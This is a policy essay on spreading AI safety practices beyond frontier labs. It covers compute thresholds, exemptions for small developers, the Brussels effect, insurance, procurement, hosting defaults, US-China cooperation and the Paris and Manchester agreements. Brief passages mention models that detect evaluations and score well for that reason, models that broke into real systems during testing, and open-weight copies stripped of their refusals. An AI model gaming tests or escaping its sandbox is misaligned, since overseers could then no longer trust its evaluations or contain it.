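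Companies of every size adopted the standard quickly, which is good evidence that making market access depend on safety practices can spread them in AI. But the standard deals mainly with forbidden content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass it and still be able to plan a cyberattack. The rules also apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little about someone elsewhere who downloads the weights.

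### Should small developers be exempt?

Testing has a large fixed cost. If a full set of evaluations and an audit cost $3 million a year, they would take 0.6% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 30% at one earning $10 million. Since most small developers build nothing dangerous, making them all pay that much would probably turn people against safety rules in general.

The argument against exempting small developers is that computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger. Newsom cited this when he vetoed SB 1047: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which also exempts small developers from most of its duties.

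His objection has become stronger since. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's database had only three models that used more than 10^26 calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. GPT-5 was not among the three. If it used fewer than 10^26 calculations, then Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used about one eleventh as many as GPT-5, used fewer than 10^25. That would put Kimi K2.5 below both the American thresholds and Europe's automatic one, although it is nearly as capable as GPT-5. These are estimates, because most companies keep their computing figures secret, and newer models may well exceed the thresholds. Still, a fixed threshold will tend to miss developers that follow the leader, because they need less computing to reach the same level of ability.

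Legislators have tried several ways to close the gap. A draft of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from larger ones if the distillation cost at least $5 million. It would not have covered a small, powerful model made by another method, and the final text dropped the provision. A draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to warn the legislature if developers behind the frontier became dangerous, but that provision was also dropped. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million to train if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in a year. Only the EU lets an official bring a smaller model under the full rules directly.

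A better trigger would probably be the model's capabilities. Every developer could run a cheap automated test of hacking and biological knowledge, and only those whose models scored above a set level would have to do the expensive work. The developer of a homework chatbot would be finished in an afternoon, but a start-up that had further trained a strong open-weight model to hack would have to do the full work. However, a developer can make a model look less able by testing it carelessly, so somebody would have to check a sample of the results.

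### Do large markets export their rules?

Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. A company may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to make two versions, and foreign governments may copy the law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied a draft of the AI Act and tentatively expected parts of it to spread in both ways.

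They list conditions that make companies apply European rules elsewhere. The European market has to be too valuable to leave, the rules have to be competently written and stricter than other countries' rules, and customers have to keep buying if compliance makes the product more expensive or slightly worse. Keeping two versions also has to be expensive, which is likely when compliance changes something early in development, because the company would then have to maintain two separate systems from that point on.

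By that last condition, some AI safety practices should spread across borders much more easily than others. A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If it tests whether that model helps people build weapons, the result holds in every country, and the developer can't limit protection of the weights to Europe. But it applies filters, labels and warnings through its service, where it can tell roughly where each user is, so it can easily switch these measures off outside Europe.

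So far, Europe doesn't seem to have caused most of the agreement between AI laws. CSIS points out that the computing threshold in most American bills came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups then helped shape rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code for AI developers. Anthropic published its first framework before either government acted.

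The EU is also under pressure to retreat. In 2024 its Council said the AI Act "can set a global standard", as quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* describes a "Washington Pull" in the other direction, and reports that the US commerce secretary made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to Europe's digital rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and are separate from the duties on developers of the largest models.

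Some American companies have responded to European digital rules by making special versions for Europe, as the theory predicts when making two versions is cheap. But the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that it is too soon to dismiss the effect, and cites a new Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of how companies use AI.

The Future of Life Institute gave France's Mistral an F, which suggests that even a strict law has little effect on a company's public conduct before anyone enforces it. The grade is weak evidence against the law itself, because the institute's experts had a cut-off in June 2026, two months before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models. Mistral may also have shown regulators documents that the experts couldn't see. The 2027 grades will be a fairer test.

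### Insurers, buyers and hosts

Fire insurers could learn from a steady supply of small, separate losses, and an inspector could see whether two wires were too close together.

AI insurance in 2026 covers ordinary mistakes better than disasters. Specialist firms insure companies against losses when their chatbots or AI agents give wrong answers or leak data. One such firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written its own safety standard and has agents audited against it, much as the fire underwriters did with wiring. But the broader trend among insurers has been away from covering AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard wording of many American insurance policies, gave insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

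Insurers have almost no past losses to use in pricing the dangers that frontier evaluations look for, and a single event could bankrupt them. A developer that releases its weights publicly may also never be liable for what strangers do with them, in which case it has no reason to buy insurance. Governments could change this by making developers liable and requiring insurance up to a fixed amount, as the United States has done for nuclear power plants since 1957, but none of the laws in the table does so.

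Large buyers can act faster than legislatures. From 2001 the World Health Organization checked medicines from individual factories, and international donors used its list to decide which HIV drugs to buy. Indian companies that met the standard won most of the business. *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) found that Indian generics made up more than 80% of the yearly volume of donor-funded HIV drugs from 2006. The children's syrups that later killed people also came from Indian companies, but they were bought by families and local distributors, and nobody required them to pass a test before they were sold.

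AI has no equivalent of that list. A buyer can ask for a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, but the certificate covers procedures, not whether a model can help with an attack. The European Commission has published voluntary template contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Hospitals, banks and ministries could go further and buy only models with published test results for hacking, biology and hijacking. This would put pressure on companies such as Z.ai and Mistral, which sell to businesses, but would have less effect on a developer that earns nothing from its users.

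After an open-weight model is released, cloud and hosting companies may have more influence over it than its original developer does. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, it switched on its own content filter by default and let customers opt out. Most businesses will use a host because the strongest models need expensive machines, so a default like this can protect many people who have never thought about it. Hosts can also watch for repeated attempts at misuse and ban accounts.

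No law in the table requires hosts to do any of this, now that SB 1047's rule for computing clusters is gone. Model-sharing sites let developers make users request access before downloading, but don't require it. The sites could also refuse to host copies of models that have been altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Those copies would move elsewhere, as pirated films do, so this would make misuse slower and less convenient but wouldn't be enough to stop a determined gang.

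### What could come free and by default

Let's Encrypt could automate web certificates because checking that someone controls a website is a mechanical task with a yes-or-no answer. Some AI safety practices resemble that task.

Isolation is the clearest example. Testing software could block internet access unless the tester deliberately turns it on, and refuse to start until it confirms the block works. This would have helped the companies whose models broke into real systems in 2026, and it would give a two-person team the same protection as Google. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods.

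Filters for training data could spread in the same way. The Singapore Consensus proposes shared filters that remove weapons-related material and images of child abuse before training. Bengio and colleagues consider the science fairly mature for child abuse images and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. They also consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. A follower that used a free, well-tested filter would save the work of building one and pass the protection on with every copy of its model. But somebody has to maintain the filter, and a public list of everything that makes a text dangerous would help attackers.

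Hosting sites could also run standard safety tests whenever a developer uploads a model, and show the results beside the download button. Developers wouldn't have to remember to run the tests, and users could compare models as car buyers compare crash ratings. But developers might train their models to pass the tests, as carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that hit the barrier in crash tests, so the questions would have to stay private and change often.

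The Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping a record of what it does, and making sure someone can interrupt it. Software could include these three by default. According to the consensus, some of the ten already have interoperable tools, but methods for groups of agents that work together still need research.

Choosing a threat model, interpreting a trial with novices and deciding to delay a launch still take judgement that few people have. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model may score well only because it detected the test. Free tools will therefore help small developers run routine evaluations, but these developers will still depend on a government institute or an outside firm for the rest.

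### Helping a rival to be safe

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when countries help their rivals control nuclear weapons. It looks at permissive action links, locks that keep a warhead from working until someone enters the right code. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with the same technology in the 1990s, the United States refused.

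Ding attributes this to how complex the locks were. A good relationship can't explain it, since the Soviet Union was the more dangerous enemy. The early locks were simple enough to share as a general idea, but later ones were part of the warhead's design, so useful help required detailed conversations between weapons scientists, who might give away other secrets. Those conversations depend on trust, and accusations of Chinese spying at American laboratories destroyed much of it in the late 1990s. American and Russian scientists had built up more trust by working together after the Cold War, and their cooperation on nuclear security went much further.

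Civil nuclear power was easier to share. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as equally eager to work with it. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has since "achieved a remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation. Foreign help isn't the only reason for that record, but the case shows that a country can adopt a technology late and still run it safely. Such cooperation can also end. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI, an American non-profit, reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

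RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the lesson of the locks to AI. The United States gains if Chinese models are safer, but help with safety could also make them more capable. RAND therefore suggests sharing procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents, rather than technical methods. It also recommends starting early, because later cooperation may depend on experts who already know one another.

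Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in a lock. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Still, plenty of safety knowledge clearly doesn't add capability. A Chinese developer would gain no capability from learning to block internet access during hacking tests, or from learning which warning signs other companies had missed.

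Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. The Singapore Consensus had contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. American policy has sometimes restricted cooperation. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. The directive may have slowed attackers, but it also kept a strong defensive tool from hospitals and software maintainers in friendly countries.

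### The institutes, Paris and Manchester

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members included Kenya but not China. In 2025 the network tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay, and found them somewhat weaker outside English. The network can't make a developer hand over a model or delay its release.

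The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) gives the network a larger role in making test results comparable and available to more countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra governments. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

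*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory. The call therefore leaves out the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models.

Developers that signed promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to have ways of shutting down models within their control. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. If they do, smaller developers and countries could use the results within days. On open-weight models, the developers only acknowledge the risk that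 people will remove safeguards.

The text is not binding. It sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but in a country with no such standards this promise adds nothing. The Seoul commitments aren't an encouraging precedent, since many of the companies that signed them were late with their promised frameworks.

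Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" has no signatories yet. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants the G20 to agree on the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

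The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact a chance to reach the developers that Paris missed. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says Britain needs both on board. But the G20's breadth also makes a weak text likely, because any large member can hold out. Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it means Britain will ask others to accept duties that it doesn't yet impose at home.

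The offer of expertise may do more good than the compact's wording. Many countries already rely on one another's checks for cars and medicines. A similar agreement for AI would commit members to recognise one another's test results and keep untested frontier models out of public services. Neither Paris nor Manchester has produced such an agreement.

### Do safety rules protect the powerful?

Rules with fixed costs can help large companies by hurting their small competitors more. The American drug industry provides some evidence. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) found that stricter drug rules after 1962 badly damaged the research productivity of small companies. The largest companies lost much less and gained sales as their competitors weakened. An AI company that already has a safety team might likewise welcome a law requiring all its competitors to hire one.

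Defenders of regulation often reply that the large companies are fighting it, but a company can oppose a rule that costs it money and still gain on its rivals once the rule passes. PISM, a Polish research institute, cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier, and names Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among the companies working against EU rules. A stronger reply is that American frontier laws exempt small developers from most duties, so for now the laws burden the leaders most. The exemption protects competition but leaves some capable models unchecked.

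Bradford also disputes the idea that regulation explains why Europe has so few large technology companies. She points instead to causes such as a fragmented market and a shortage of capital for risky ventures. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* uses her 2024 paper to argue that deregulation targets the wrong problem. Bradford's argument concerns digital rules in general, and a start-up near the AI frontier could still find a particular test too expensive.

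Rich countries could also use safety as a reason to keep technology to themselves, or write standards that only their own companies can meet. The American export directive lends some support to this concern, as does what CSIS calls the conspicuous absence of poorer countries from the discussions that shaped the main laws. HIV drugs are the best counterexample, because a strict international standard let Indian factories sell to buyers who might otherwise have trusted only Western brands. This worked because the WHO checked that factories met the standard and donors funded the purchases. A similar standard for AI would hurt a Kenyan start-up that had to buy an audit in San Francisco, but would do it little harm if Kenya's own institute could run the test for free.
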